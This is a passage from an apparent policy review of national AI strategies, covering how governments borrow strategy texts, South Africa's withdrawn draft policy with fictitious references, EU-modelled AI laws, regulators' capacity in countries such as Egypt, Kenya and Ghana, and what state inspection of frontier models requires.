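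The review points out that countries can imitate each other's strategies because the documents are often online. The staff, budget and arguments that made a strategy work are much less visible, so a government that relies on the text is likely to miss some of them. The review also criticises the proposal to combine five countries' practices because it gives no criteria for choosing among them. It adds that Mauritius, the first African country to publish a strategy, gave little attention to the informal sector, which is the largest employer in most developing countries.

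Copying is therefore a sensible way to produce a first draft. A government that is learning should later change the parts that don't fit. By 2025, most major economies had updated their strategies or were doing so, and Faveri and Bhasin found that the newer versions put more weight on computing power, control over data and safety. But an update alone is weak evidence of learning, because a government can also copy the new priorities from other countries.

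### What should happen, and by when

Defenders and critics both expect a gap between paper and practice at first, so any test needs deadlines. These are rough judgements, counted from the date of publication:

| If this is true | We should see | Within |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy gives reformers something to demand | The responsible ministry has staff and money for the work, and answers publicly for missed targets | 2 to 3 years |
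| Public promises bind governments later | Most of the promised oversight bodies are open and using their powers, especially where campaign groups are active | 5 years |
| A strategy attracts investors and partners | New funding grows faster than in similar countries without a strategy | 3 years, or 5 to 10 for new industries |
| Copying is a first step in learning | A revised strategy drops or changes borrowed parts, and the government explains why from its own experience | 5 years |

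Two or three years give a government at least two annual budgets in which to find the money. Kenya and Rwanda chose five years for their own plans. Kerry and Mishra consider five to ten years realistic for new industries because countries have to train workers, develop suppliers and build up data and standards.

One country's slow start would not refute the case for borrowing strategies, because some governments will miss a deadline due to an election or a financial crisis. The case would be much harder to defend if most governments missed the five-year deadlines. The treaty research gives little reason to expect that waiting fifteen years instead would help. Countries that had published a strategy by the end of 2020 have now had nearly six years or more.

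## How alike the strategies are and how they are written

National AI strategies can cover the same topics, give those topics similar weight, or share whole sentences. Shared topics alone are weak evidence that one strategy borrowed from another.

### What most strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin compared the topics covered in 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. After a first reading, they drew up a list of goals, approaches and principles, then reread every strategy and marked each item as present or absent. For example, they marked training highly skilled AI workers as present in Spain's 2024 strategy because it mentions new university courses and grants.

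To turn such counts into a measure of similarity, imagine picking two strategies at random. They agree on an item if both include it or both leave it out. If a share p of all strategies include the item:

chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For ethical use of AI, p is 68 ÷ 74, or 0.919. The chance that both strategies include it is 0.919², or about 0.84, and the chance that both omit it is 0.081², or about 0.01. They therefore agree with a probability of about 0.85. For human rights as a goal, p is 0.311 and the probability is about 0.57. The same calculation for six of the items gives:

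| Item | Strategies that include it (of 74) | Two strategies agree | Both include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 92% | 92% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 85% | 84% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 71% | 68% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 68% | 64% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 57% | 10% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 68% | 4% |

The chance that two strategies agree on an item is lowest, at 50 percent, when exactly half of all the strategies include it, so the 57 percent for human rights is close to the minimum. Two strategies also agree when both leave an item out. They are as likely to agree about national security as about becoming an AI leader, but on security they usually agree because neither makes it a goal.

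Strategies can agree much less on more specific items. Nearly every strategy promises ethical AI, but fewer than 35 of the 74 mention respect for human dignity. If the number is 34, two strategies chosen at random match on dignity about half the time, as two coin tosses would. The low count of 23 for human rights may leave out some strategies that promise to respect them, because Faveri and Bhasin code rights separately as a goal and as a principle.

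They also conclude that the strategies have become more alike, especially since 2020. But their counts show that any such change on the most popular items was small. Thirty-five of the 74 strategies date from 2017 to 2020. Even if all three strategies without research support were among those 35, the share that included it would have risen only from 91 percent in the early strategies to 100 percent in the later ones. For ethical use, the largest possible rise is from 83 to 100 percent. Governments largely agreed on these two points from early on, so any later convergence must have been mostly on other items.

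The sample also leaves out strategies that Faveri and Bhasin could not access and those not written in English. They report 11 non-English exclusions, but their appendix labels 20 countries' strategies as non-English, including those of Argentina, Chile and Colombia. They count an updated strategy as a separate one, so the whole set looks more alike when a government keeps its old priorities. They also don't report whether a second reader would have coded the strategies the same way.

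### Which regional strategies countries follow

African strategies match their regional strategy most closely. Only two of their goals are missing from the African Union's text. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI policy specialists are using the regional strategy as a blueprint.

The dates fit this explanation only in part. The African Union published its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, after Mauritius and Rwanda had produced theirs, and Nigeria's came out one month later. The early national strategies may have influenced the continental one, or both may have drawn on the same international documents. A regional strategy that covers almost everything will also match most national strategies, even those written without reference to it.

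EU member states largely agree with the European Commission on economic goals and regulation, but many give less attention to diversity and inclusion. In the Nordic-Baltic region, the regional and national strategies share broad ethical values but only ten approaches. Faveri and Bhasin describe the regional strategy as more a declaration of values than a plan, so it gives national officials little to copy.

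### Same topics, different emphasis

Faveri and Bhasin would code a strategy that mentions ethics in one paragraph the same way as one that devotes three chapters to it. Studies that measure emphasis find more variety among strategies.

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, analysed the latest strategies of 56 countries. The article appeared on the London School of Economics' business blog and uses data from x.Machina, a policy-mapping platform that they founded. They scored each text on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Their method allows two strategies to count as similar even if they use different words. When they grouped the strategies by their scores, they got four clusters:

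| Main emphasis | Some of the countries |
|---|---|
| Balanced, with more on ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth, with climate and data | United States, United Kingdom, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, with more on the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Peru |
| Little on any of the eight themes | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

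Antoine and Chalmers find little sign in the texts that countries follow an American, a European or a Chinese model, although commentators often sort them this way. EU members fall into several clusters, and China shares one with India and Japan.

These clusters are less certain than they look in a table. Clustering methods will divide almost any set of data into groups, and the article doesn't report how clearly the four are separated. A country's place also depends on the document chosen. Antoine and Chalmers used the American action plan of July 2025, and say that using the shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have changed the United States' place.

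Earlier studies also found differences. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) found considerable variation in the role that 22 countries and the EU planned for the state. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) rated strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management and capacity development. Some countries put more weight on the promise of AI and others on its risks.

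Researchers disagree about whether national AI strategies cluster by region. George Mason University's *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’* (2025) describes regional clusters, using topic modelling, a statistical method that looks for words that tend to occur together. Neighbouring governments may share a vocabulary without sharing priorities, which could explain why topic modelling finds regional clusters and Antoine and Chalmers's method does not.

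The studies of topics and of emphasis are compatible, because most governments cover similar topics but choose for themselves which to stress. That counts against the idea that they are all copying one foreign model, but it does not show that they chose well. If governments fitted their strategies to local conditions, we would expect countries with similar economies to have similar priorities, and it is hard to see which conditions Ethiopia shares with Sweden but not with Malawi.

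### Shared sentences

Copied wording would be stronger evidence of borrowing than shared topics, because other causes of similarity are unlikely to produce the same long sentence twice. Das and Guha point out that documents can also be similar because of common technical requirements or the small number of categories available for describing AI.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic search for copied passages in national AI strategies. The nearest comparison is *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,539 pages of AI guidance issued by education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico. Like most national strategies, these documents aren't binding, and they were written within about three years in response to the same new technology.

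The contents were again very similar. Data privacy and academic integrity each appeared in 97 percent of the documents. Memon and colleagues compared the texts with a template from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative. Wyoming had used the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah had adapted it. They also found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 almost identical sentences across the documents. The phrase count overstates the copying because the phrases overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them. Most of the guidance was evidently not copied, but a few states had borrowed heavily.

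An analysis of citations found a similar pattern. Of the 36 documents, 28 cited TeachAI and 21 cited another state, most often early publishers such as Oregon and Washington. Only eight of the 61 citations between states showed that a state had adopted something specific, such as a model or a policy template. The rest pointed readers to the other state's work.

Memon and colleagues also tested whether the guidance reflected local needs by comparing the topics in each document with the state's rural population, broadband access, school spending, political leaning and other characteristics. They found almost no relationship. States whose guidance covered funding and budgets spent a median of US$17,785 per pupil, against US$17,102 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one of the few exceptions, guidance from states with more Indigenous pupils was more likely to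 mention Indigenous communities.

This supports the critics' prediction that content follows outside models more closely than local needs. The evidence is only suggestive for national strategies, since American states share a federal government, a language and several national education charities. Yes-or-no coding can also miss adaptation to local needs, because a rural state and an urban one could both discuss internet access but recommend different things. But the method would work for national strategies, and it could show how many governments used the same template.

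### How governments write a strategy

Governments can get plenty of help writing a strategy. *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), divides the work into seven stages, from setting up a task force to launching and adjusting the strategy. It also includes sample terms of reference for the task force, interview and workshop guides, and templates for a communications plan.

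The handbook's list of building blocks comes from an analysis of more than 30 existing strategies. A government that works through the list will probably produce a strategy that covers the usual topics. That strategy may then become evidence for the next handbook, so a topic can come to seem essential mainly because earlier strategies included it.

In the handbook, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya also try to prevent empty strategies. They don't assume that every country needs a national AI strategy, and suggest that some could cover AI in a broader digital strategy instead. They say that any national strategy must have enough money, people and technology behind it, and they devote a stage to preparing for implementation. A template can therefore spread good planning as well as standard phrases, if governments use the later chapters too.

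UNESCO offers a Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. It leads to a national report with recommendations. The UN Development Programme helps governments draft their strategies, and supported the one Gabon was close to finishing in November 2026.

The OECD is developing a toolkit that could make borrowing other countries' AI policies almost automatic. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, officials fill in a questionnaire about their country's policies and priorities, and an AI module then suggests relevant policies from elsewhere. These suggestions may fit local conditions better than a general template, because the module takes the country's priorities and region into account. In its preparation worksheet, the OECD (2026) also asks whether the strategy sets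 out responsibilities, timelines and monitoring, and whether it has a budget for several years, which are hard questions for a government that has no plans beyond publishing a document.

Consultants sell similar help. BCG's *Building blocks for national AI strategy and implementation* draws lessons from Vietnam, Egypt and the Indian state of Telangana. Ghi and Srivastava, two consultants who compared ten countries' AI policies for the government of Singapore, chose countries with similar income per person and capacity for innovation. That makes Singapore less likely to copy a policy that doesn't suit it than if they had picked the most famous strategies. A poorer country would need to compare itself with different countries, and might find fewer peers with a record worth studying.

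A country can accept outside help with its strategy and still involve local people. Google helped pay for Nigeria's strategy, but Bjurman Bergman and Appaya also report that more than 120 researchers, company staff, civil society representatives and others produced a draft at a four-day workshop. Egypt relied more on experts, and set up a national AI council of officials and independent specialists to develop its strategy and oversee its implementation.

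Lists of contributors can mislead readers about who shaped a text. Of the 22 American school guidance documents that credited anyone, 21 cited a non-profit organisation as a source, but only seven named one as a contributor. Most of the people named worked for schools or state education departments. Outsiders had more influence through the sources drafters used than through helping to write the guidance. The people affected had even less say, since students contributed in five states and parents in none.

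### South Africa's withdrawn draft

Few drafting processes have gone as badly wrong as South Africa's. The cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in the spring of 2026. The government published it in its official gazette on 10 April and set a deadline of 10 June for comments.

The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes an ambitious draft with six pillars, including skills, inclusive growth and responsible governance. The draft proposed four new AI bodies (a commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson) and an "insurance superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI when it was unclear who was liable. DLA Piper notes that the draft left open how the new bodies would monitor companies and who would pay for the fund.

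The drafters drew on the EU's AI Act and on UNESCO and OECD principles. They also anchored the policy in South Africa's constitution and in Ubuntu, an African philosophy that stresses people's ties to each other. The draft's six principles for responsible AI were fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft has long published the same six. Two teams would be unlikely to arrive at the same list independently, though the drafters may have taken it from another document that had already borrowed it.

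Within about two weeks, the news outlet News24 discovered that several of the academic sources in the reference list did not exist. DLA Piper puts the share at at least 10 percent. Experts suspected that an AI system had invented the missing sources. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the references were fictitious and announced that he was withdrawing the draft. According to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, he called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said that it had damaged the draft's credibility. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, and ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that it took effect through a gazette notice dated 12 June.

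The document is a strong example for critics of national AI strategies, because some of its references did not let readers check where its claims came from. The department and the cabinet had both let the document through. Malatsi later admitted that officials had not examined the bibliography, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. If the government had trouble checking a reference list, it would probably also struggle to audit AI systems through four new bodies.

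Defenders could reply that this was a draft for public comment, and that public scrutiny worked. A journalist found the errors long before the policy could take effect, and the minister withdrew it instead of defending it. The false references are also poor evidence of copying, since drafters who copied a foreign policy along with its sources would have had real references.

Using AI to help write a document also doesn't prove that a government isn't serious. Eleven of the 36 American school guidance documents disclose some use of AI in their editing. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) discloses that its team used AI models to code data and shorten earlier drafts. It also says that people reviewed the outputs, which the South African drafters did not do.

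On balance, the episode is stronger evidence of careless checking than of mimicry. The new draft will be more informative. The critics will be right if it corrects only the bibliography, but fewer new bodies, a budget and clear powers for the regulator would show that the government has learned from the first attempt.

Nobody outside the process can yet judge South Africa's redrafted AI policy, which will stay unpublished until the cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). The redraft was due before the cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised (Van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In late November 2026, officials told parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief its members on the new text (Whitehead,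 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Members were meanwhile considering whether the country needed a dedicated AI law. The government is preparing the redraft with very little of the public scrutiny that caught the errors in the first draft.

### Laws modelled on the EU's AI Act

Other countries' drafters, like South Africa's, have drawn on EU rules. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets strict duties for high-risk ones such as hiring software, and requires transparency for some others, for instance telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Several governments besides Kazakhstan's have adopted this basic design but changed important parts of it.

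South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets additional duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, much like the European high-risk category. But it has no list of banned uses, and its highest fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000). The European act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 is closer to the European model, with both banned and high-risk uses. It would also require AI developers to pay copyright holders for using their works in training, which the European act does not.

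In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, these countries have practised emulation rather than copying. Their reasons are harder to establish. The World Bank mentions access to the European market as one reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a Korean company that sells a high-risk system in Europe must follow the European rules whatever Korean law requires. A similar law at home mainly saves the company from having to meet two conflicting sets of rules.

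The small Korean fines could mean that the law is mostly symbolic, or that the government wants companies to adapt before it punishes anyone. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's duties took effect before the EU's duties for high-risk AI, which the EU has postponed. Some of the earliest evidence on whether the European design works may therefore come from South Korea, which borrowed it.

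## What governments do after publishing a strategy

A government can write an original strategy and ignore it, or copy one and carry it out. To find out which has happened, an outsider needs evidence from after publication. Five things are fairly easy to look for:

- **A responsible body:** An office or regulator with the job of overseeing AI is open. A plan to create one doesn't count.
- **A budget line:** The government has set aside money for the work. An estimate of what it would cost doesn't count.
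- **Legal powers:** The body can demand information and order a company or ministry to change or stop something.
- **Staff in post:** People work there, and some of them know about AI.
- **A recorded use of the powers:** The body has made at least one dated decision about a particular system.

All five take more effort than writing a document, so a government that only wanted the document has little reason to provide them. A recorded decision is the most informative of the five, because someone must have had the authority and time to make it. But one decision in ten years would be a poor record. A regulator can also get results through advice that never becomes public.

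### Six countries

The table applies these tests to two rich countries (Canada and Singapore), one low-income country (Rwanda), and three countries in between. It includes regulators that enforce older laws, since they can often act on AI too. "Not established" means the question is open, not that the answer is no.

| | Responsible body | Money for AI oversight | Legal powers | AI staff | Recorded use on AI |
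|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, an AI safety institute and privacy regulators | C$50 million over five years for the institute | Partly, through privacy law | Not established | Yes, 2021 |
| Singapore | Yes, existing regulators | Not established | Yes, for example over medical software | Not established | Not established |
| Egypt | Yes, an AI council and a data protection centre | Not established | Partly, AI law still in drafting | Not established | Not established |
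| Kenya | Yes, a data protection commissioner | Not established | Yes, over personal data | Not established | Yes, 2023 |
| Ghana | Partly, promised AI office not open in April 2026 | Not established | Yes, over personal data | None in the promised office | Not established |
| Rwanda | Partly, promised AI office not open in April 2026 | US$1.2 million found by 2023 for the whole AI policy | Yes, over personal data | None in the promised office | Not established |

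Every country in the table has at least one body with some relevant power, usually under a law that has little to do with its AI strategy. The money and staff these bodies devote to AI are much harder to establish, partly because a regulator's accounts may not list AI work separately.

In Canada, different bodies hold the money and the legal powers. The safety institute, which the government launched in November 2024, has a budget but cannot order a company to do anything. In the decision listed in the table, privacy commissioners found in 2021 that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had broken Canadian law, but they had no power to fine it.

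The World Bank reports that Singapore's Health Sciences Authority revised its medical software guidelines in 2025 to cover machine learning. The guidelines are based on a 2007 law, so the regulator did not need to wait for an AI act. In *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (allAfrica, 2026), Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng praises Singapore for a different step, a governance framework for AI agents that it announced in January 2026. She takes this as a sign that institutions focused on execution can move quickly. But the framework is another document, and only a decision based on it would show that it works.

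In 2023, Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner suspended the operations of Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. The World Bank treats this as an example of existing law applied to AI, although the commissioner was concerned about the collection of personal data. Kenya published its AI strategy two years later, so the strategy cannot have caused the suspension.

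### Egypt after two strategies

Egypt has had longer than most countries to put an AI strategy into practice. The government created a national AI council in 2019, published a first strategy for 2021 to 2023, and followed it in 2025 with a second that runs to 2030, according to *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026) by AFTE, an Egyptian free-expression group.

The council has followed up on the strategy, approving a progress report in September 2026 on the first half of the year. The main results included more than 40 AI applications for government and banks, an educational app and a "smart judicial assistant", according to the newspaper Al-Dostor's *Egypt approves report on AI achievements for the first half of 2026* (2026, in Arabic). The communications ministry has also developed Karnak, a large language model for Arabic. The OECD reports that public bodies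 already use Karnak to process documents and support services. This is much more than a government would need to do if it only wanted to look modern.

Oversight has moved more slowly. Egypt was still finishing the draft of its AI law in early November 2026, according to *Egypt intends to issue a dedicated AI law to regulate its use and governance* (El-Sayed, 2026, in Arabic). Until the law passes, the government relies on laws about personal data, cybercrime, consumer protection and telecommunications, and on a 2022 financial technology law that includes rules on using AI to process consumers' data.

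The data protection law dates from 2020. Parliament gave the ministry six months to issue the detailed regulations, but AFTE notes that they came only on 1 November 2025. Companies then had a year to comply, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Egypt regulatory update on data privacy* (2026), and those that handle personal data must get a licence or permit from the Personal Data Protection Centre. The centre was due to be fully operational by November 2026. Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt's data watchdog to be fully operational by November 2026* reports that it would first help organisations comply, and would investigate data breaches and well-founded complaints. Its acting chief executive, Suzanne El Akabaoui, said it would not begin with full-scale audits and inspections.

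A new regulator has good reasons to start gently. If it tried to audit everyone in its first month, it would take on more than it could yet handle. The delay before it started is harder to defend, because Egyptians waited about six years after the law passed for a regulator that could fully enforce it.

The first strategy covered education, agriculture, health and water, and the second adds energy, transport, tourism, the courts and many other parts of government. AFTE asks how officials assessed the first strategy before they expanded it. It also points out that the planned uses of AI in the courts include assessing cases against the law and earlier rulings, which the EU classes as high-risk. The government launched its judicial assistant before it had an AI law.

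Drafting has also become less open. The first strategy named the experts who helped write it, but the second names none. AFTE found that consultations involved companies, technical experts, public institutions and international initiatives, but not parliament or civil society. AFTE is an advocacy group, and its main benchmark, the EU's AI Act, is demanding. But its question about the first strategy would matter under any standard, because a government can't learn from its last plan without knowing what the plan achieved.

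### Data protection as a guide

No one appears to have counted the money and staff that governments worldwide devote to overseeing AI. The nearest substitute is data protection, where regulators have worked for longer.

In 2025 the World Bank surveyed regulators in 53 economies about their legal framework for data protection, their institutional arrangements, and how they implement and enforce the rules. It scored the answers from 0 to 1 against a minimum set of practices for safe and trustworthy markets. In every income group, legal frameworks scored higher than enforcement, and enforcement fell short of the minimum.

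The sample is mostly from Europe and Central Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and sub-Saharan Africa, so it reveals little about the rest of Asia or the Middle East. The regulators also assessed themselves, and they may have exaggerated how well they enforce the rules, which outsiders cannot easily check. If so, the real gap is wider than the scores suggest. But a regulator that hopes for a bigger budget has a reason to understate its enforcement.

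In a separate survey, the World Bank asked data protection authorities whether they had enough money to handle complaints, investigate, hire staff and provide training. In low-income countries, 43 percent strongly disagreed that they did, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. There are only about 25 low-income countries, so if each has one authority, the 43 percent is at most ten authorities, and a few different answers would change it noticeably. The survey also measured opinions, so two authorities with equally tight budgets might answer differently.

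Data protection is only a rough proxy for AI oversight. A data protection authority can often decide a case by reading records and asking a company what it collects. Finding out whether an AI system is safe may require testing it, which takes different skills and equipment. Many possible harms also have little to do with personal data, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice about medicines.

Even so, the proxy probably makes AI oversight look better than it is. Almost all of the 121 economies in another World Bank database have a data protection law, and 43 require organisations to tell people when an automated system makes a decision about them. If regulators still struggle to enforce laws this common, newer AI bodies are likely to struggle more. This could be wrong, mainly because AI is fashionable and a finance ministry might fund an AI office more willingly than a privacy regulator.

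African officials gave a similar account at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, attended by government representatives from 12 countries. The OECD, which helped to organise it, concluded that most countries were still developing clear mandates, coordination between ministries and ways to monitor progress. Most had regulators with relevant responsibilities, but these regulators had limited technical capacity to assess AI risks. Money for maintaining AI systems often ran out after the pilot phase. The French and British governments supported the event, and officials have a reason to stress what they lack when they talk to donors. But such weaknesses are also embarrassing to admit, so officials are less likely to have invented them.

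### Strategies and practice in Arab countries

Research from 2026 suggests that the rich Gulf states do not have much stronger safeguards than their neighbours, so a shortage of money is probably not the main reason for weak oversight.

*A Mapping of National AI Strategies Across Select SWANA Countries* (2026), by the non-profit Digital Action, covers Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates, all in South-West Asia and North Africa (SWANA). It describes governments that increasingly talk about ethical AI, some of which have set up oversight bodies or drafted laws. But safeguards remained weak, voluntary or absent, regardless of how far a country had got in adopting AI. Oversight requires a government that is willing to let inspectors criticise it, as well as the money to pay them.

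The researchers could not find Tunisia's strategy, although the government and the media had both referred to it. However, the OECD's *Tunisia AI Roadmap* (2025), a policy repository entry submitted by Tunisia's own contact point, describes objectives and a proposed action plan. The Arab Reform Initiative's *AI in the national*, a comparison of Arab strategies, left Tunisia out because the country's document contained only a methodology and an action plan. Tunisia may therefore have a plan that researchers classify differently, or a fuller strategy that it never released, which Tunisians could not use to hold the government to its promises.

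The other study, Bendob's *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Arab Monetary Fund, 2026), used software to analyse the language of strategy documents from 11 countries. It compared the results with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which rates 174 countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

The less prepared countries had higher ambitions, while the more advanced countries aimed for less than they could already do. Ethical principles were common in the strategies, but countries were much less prepared to act on them. Bendob also identified a group of "High-Tech Hubs" that had sophisticated infrastructure but lacked ethical governance, which agrees with Digital Action's finding that wealth does not guarantee safeguards.

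The high ambitions of less prepared countries are weaker evidence of empty promises than they may seem. A country without data centres has more reason to write about building them than a country that already has several. The index also measures general conditions, such as skills and infrastructure, so a country could score well and still have nobody who examines AI systems. To show that the promises were empty, researchers would have to check in a few years which ones governments had kept.

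The two studies also differ in what they include. Digital Action reports that Morocco has not published relevant policies, but Bendob includes Morocco among his 11 countries. He may have counted a broader digital strategy, since he also discusses digital strategies that contain AI plans.

### Rich countries have the gap too

The EU has one of the world's most detailed AI laws but was not ready to apply all of it on time. It has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. It has also postponed the duties for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

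The technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the act. The delay therefore had some of the same causes as weak enforcement elsewhere, including a lack of institutions.

But the EU changed its law openly and published the new dates, so this is not decoupling. Job applicants and borrowers must still wait another 16 months for protections that the EU had already agreed to give them. A second postponement would be hard to distinguish from non-enforcement.

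The United Kingdom chose to rely on its existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper required them to assess how they could apply five general principles to AI and to identify gaps in their rules. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied regulators in fields including competition, health, finance and communications. According to the World Bank, the institute found that they shared problems, including limited knowledge of AI and too little coordination with each other. These problems are serious because the UK's approach depends on these regulators.

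British regulators' shortage of AI specialists is still a smaller problem than Rwanda's or Ghana's. A British regulator can hire or train specialists because it already has an office, a budget and experience of using its powers. The World Bank suggests that regulators share a hub of AI experts where it would be impractical for each to employ its own. Such a hub could help a poorer country even more, but only if that country has working regulators to advise.

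### Where governments have acted

Some of the clearest examples of oversight come from regulators using older laws rather than AI-specific ones. In 2023 Senegal's data protection commission rejected a company's application to monitor its employees with facial recognition. That decision led the commission to issue a directive limiting the use of biometric data in all workplaces.

In January 2026 the Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's AI assistant, under a 2012 cybercrime law. Officials cited its association with sexually explicit content made without people's consent. They lifted the ban five days later, after xAI strengthened its safeguards. It is less clear whether smaller countries can usually get foreign companies to make such changes.

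These cases support the OECD's advice that countries with limited capacity may gain more from enforcing existing rules than from creating new institutions. Someone who checked only whether a country had an AI office would miss both cases.

Other governments are trying to learn through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The World Bank cites an analysis that found AI sandboxes in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand were most useful for learning and building capacity. Officials can see how companies build and use AI systems before deciding what to regulate.

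Sandboxes for financial technology have cost from about US$25,000 to more than US$1 million. Rwanda could afford one at the low end of that range, but one at the high end would have taken most of the money it had found for its AI policy by 2023. A regulator that only watches also risks letting companies shape the rules.

Namibia's research commission opened a National AI Institute on 23 September 2026. *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the commission organised the institute around weaknesses found in its own assessment. Defenders of policy borrowing would hope to see this, because a government that starts from its own problems is less likely to copy an unsuitable solution. The institute is too new to have much of a record.

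Ghana has deployed AI faster than it has provided ways to challenge it. In February 2026 its revenue authority began using software called Publican AI at the port of Tema to check the declared value of imports. allAfrica reports that customs revenue rose within weeks from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis. The software may not have caused the whole increase, since trade also varies from month to month.

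Importers could not find out how customs had arrived at its valuations. Disputes went to a secretariat in Accra that sat only twice a week, so a trader whose goods the system flagged on a Monday waited until Thursday for a hearing. In April, freight forwarders and other trade groups went on strike over the lack of a working appeals process. The missing Responsible AI Office might have dealt with such complaints.

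### How the predictions have fared

The critics' prediction that governments would publish strategies faster than they funded and staffed them has held up best. The missing AI bodies in Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia fit it, and so do the data protection scores. But these examples don't show how many of the 95 countries with strategies are in the same position. Such cases may also be overrepresented, because researchers and journalists have more reason to write about a missing office than about one that opened on schedule.

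The prediction that governments would measure success by adoption fits Egypt. The main results in its progress report are applications and programmes, not systems examined or faults corrected. Egypt has had a strategy for five years, so it should have some examined systems and corrected faults to report as well.

So far, less evidence supports the defenders of borrowed strategies. If they are right that a strategy gives reformers something to demand, the responsible body should have staff and money within two or three years. Rwanda missed that deadline for its AI office. Ghana still had no AI office two and a half years after it first launched its strategy, but it launched a new version in April 2026. Counting from then, it has until at least 2028. Because a government can reset the deadline this way whenever it likes, observers should count from when it first made a promise.

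Egypt is a test case for the five-year deadline for oversight bodies to open and use their powers. It has an AI council, and its data protection centre was due to be fully operational by November 2026, but the AI law was unfinished and inspections were to come later. Egypt's revised strategy is also weak evidence that the government learned from the first one, unless the government can show that the first strategy's results justified the expansion.

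Egypt and Ghana fit neither account neatly. Both governments use AI systems they have built or bought, so "mimicry" does not describe their strategies as a whole. It may still describe their promises about oversight, since both governments introduced the software well before there was any reliable way to challenge it.

Kenya may be a fairer test of the case for borrowing. Its strategy will be two years old in March 2027, and one of its regulators has already suspended a well-known technology project. If Kenya still has no budget or specialists for AI oversight by March 2028, it will be hard to blame the inexperience of its institutions.

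## Which states can inspect advanced AI models

Kenya's data protection commissioner was able to suspend Worldcoin with an ordinary privacy law and the will to use it. Examining a frontier model takes much more, and few governments have everything they would need.

### What an inspection requires

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. It first needs either the legal power to demand access to the model or an agreement with the developer. If it also wants to know how the developer tested the model, it needs access to company records. It also needs skilled inspectors, because a clumsy test can miss an ability that a good hacker would find.

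The tests also require computing power, since an AI agent may have to attempt each task many times. If the inspectors keep a copy of the model or detailed results, they need secure facilities, because a leak would help the attackers they are worried about. If the model turns out to be dangerous, someone needs the authority to act, for example by delaying its release.

If a government lacks one requirement, the others may be of little use. A government with a strong law but no engineers could not check the documents it received. Without legal authority, even good engineers could only report a fault to the developer, not require a fix. A lack of computers or expertise is easier to remedy than a lack of legal authority, because a government can rent computers and hire outside experts.

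Small institutes can also save money by choosing their tests carefully. France's institute advises evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

### What each depth of access reveals

| Access | What inspectors can learn | What they would still miss |
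|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves, including in local languages | What the model can do without its safety filters |
| Unreleased model | Which dangerous abilities it has, while the developer can still fix them | Whether the developer changes the model after the test |
| Weights | What the model can do after retraining, and something of how it works inside | How the developer uses and monitors it |
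| Internal records | Whether the developer followed its own procedures, and what its own tests found | How the model behaves in situations that nobody tested |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. Inspectors who have them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't watch. They can also retrain it slightly to see whether safety training hid a dangerous ability rather than removing it. But anyone who steals the weights has a working copy of the model, so this kind of access requires the tightest security.

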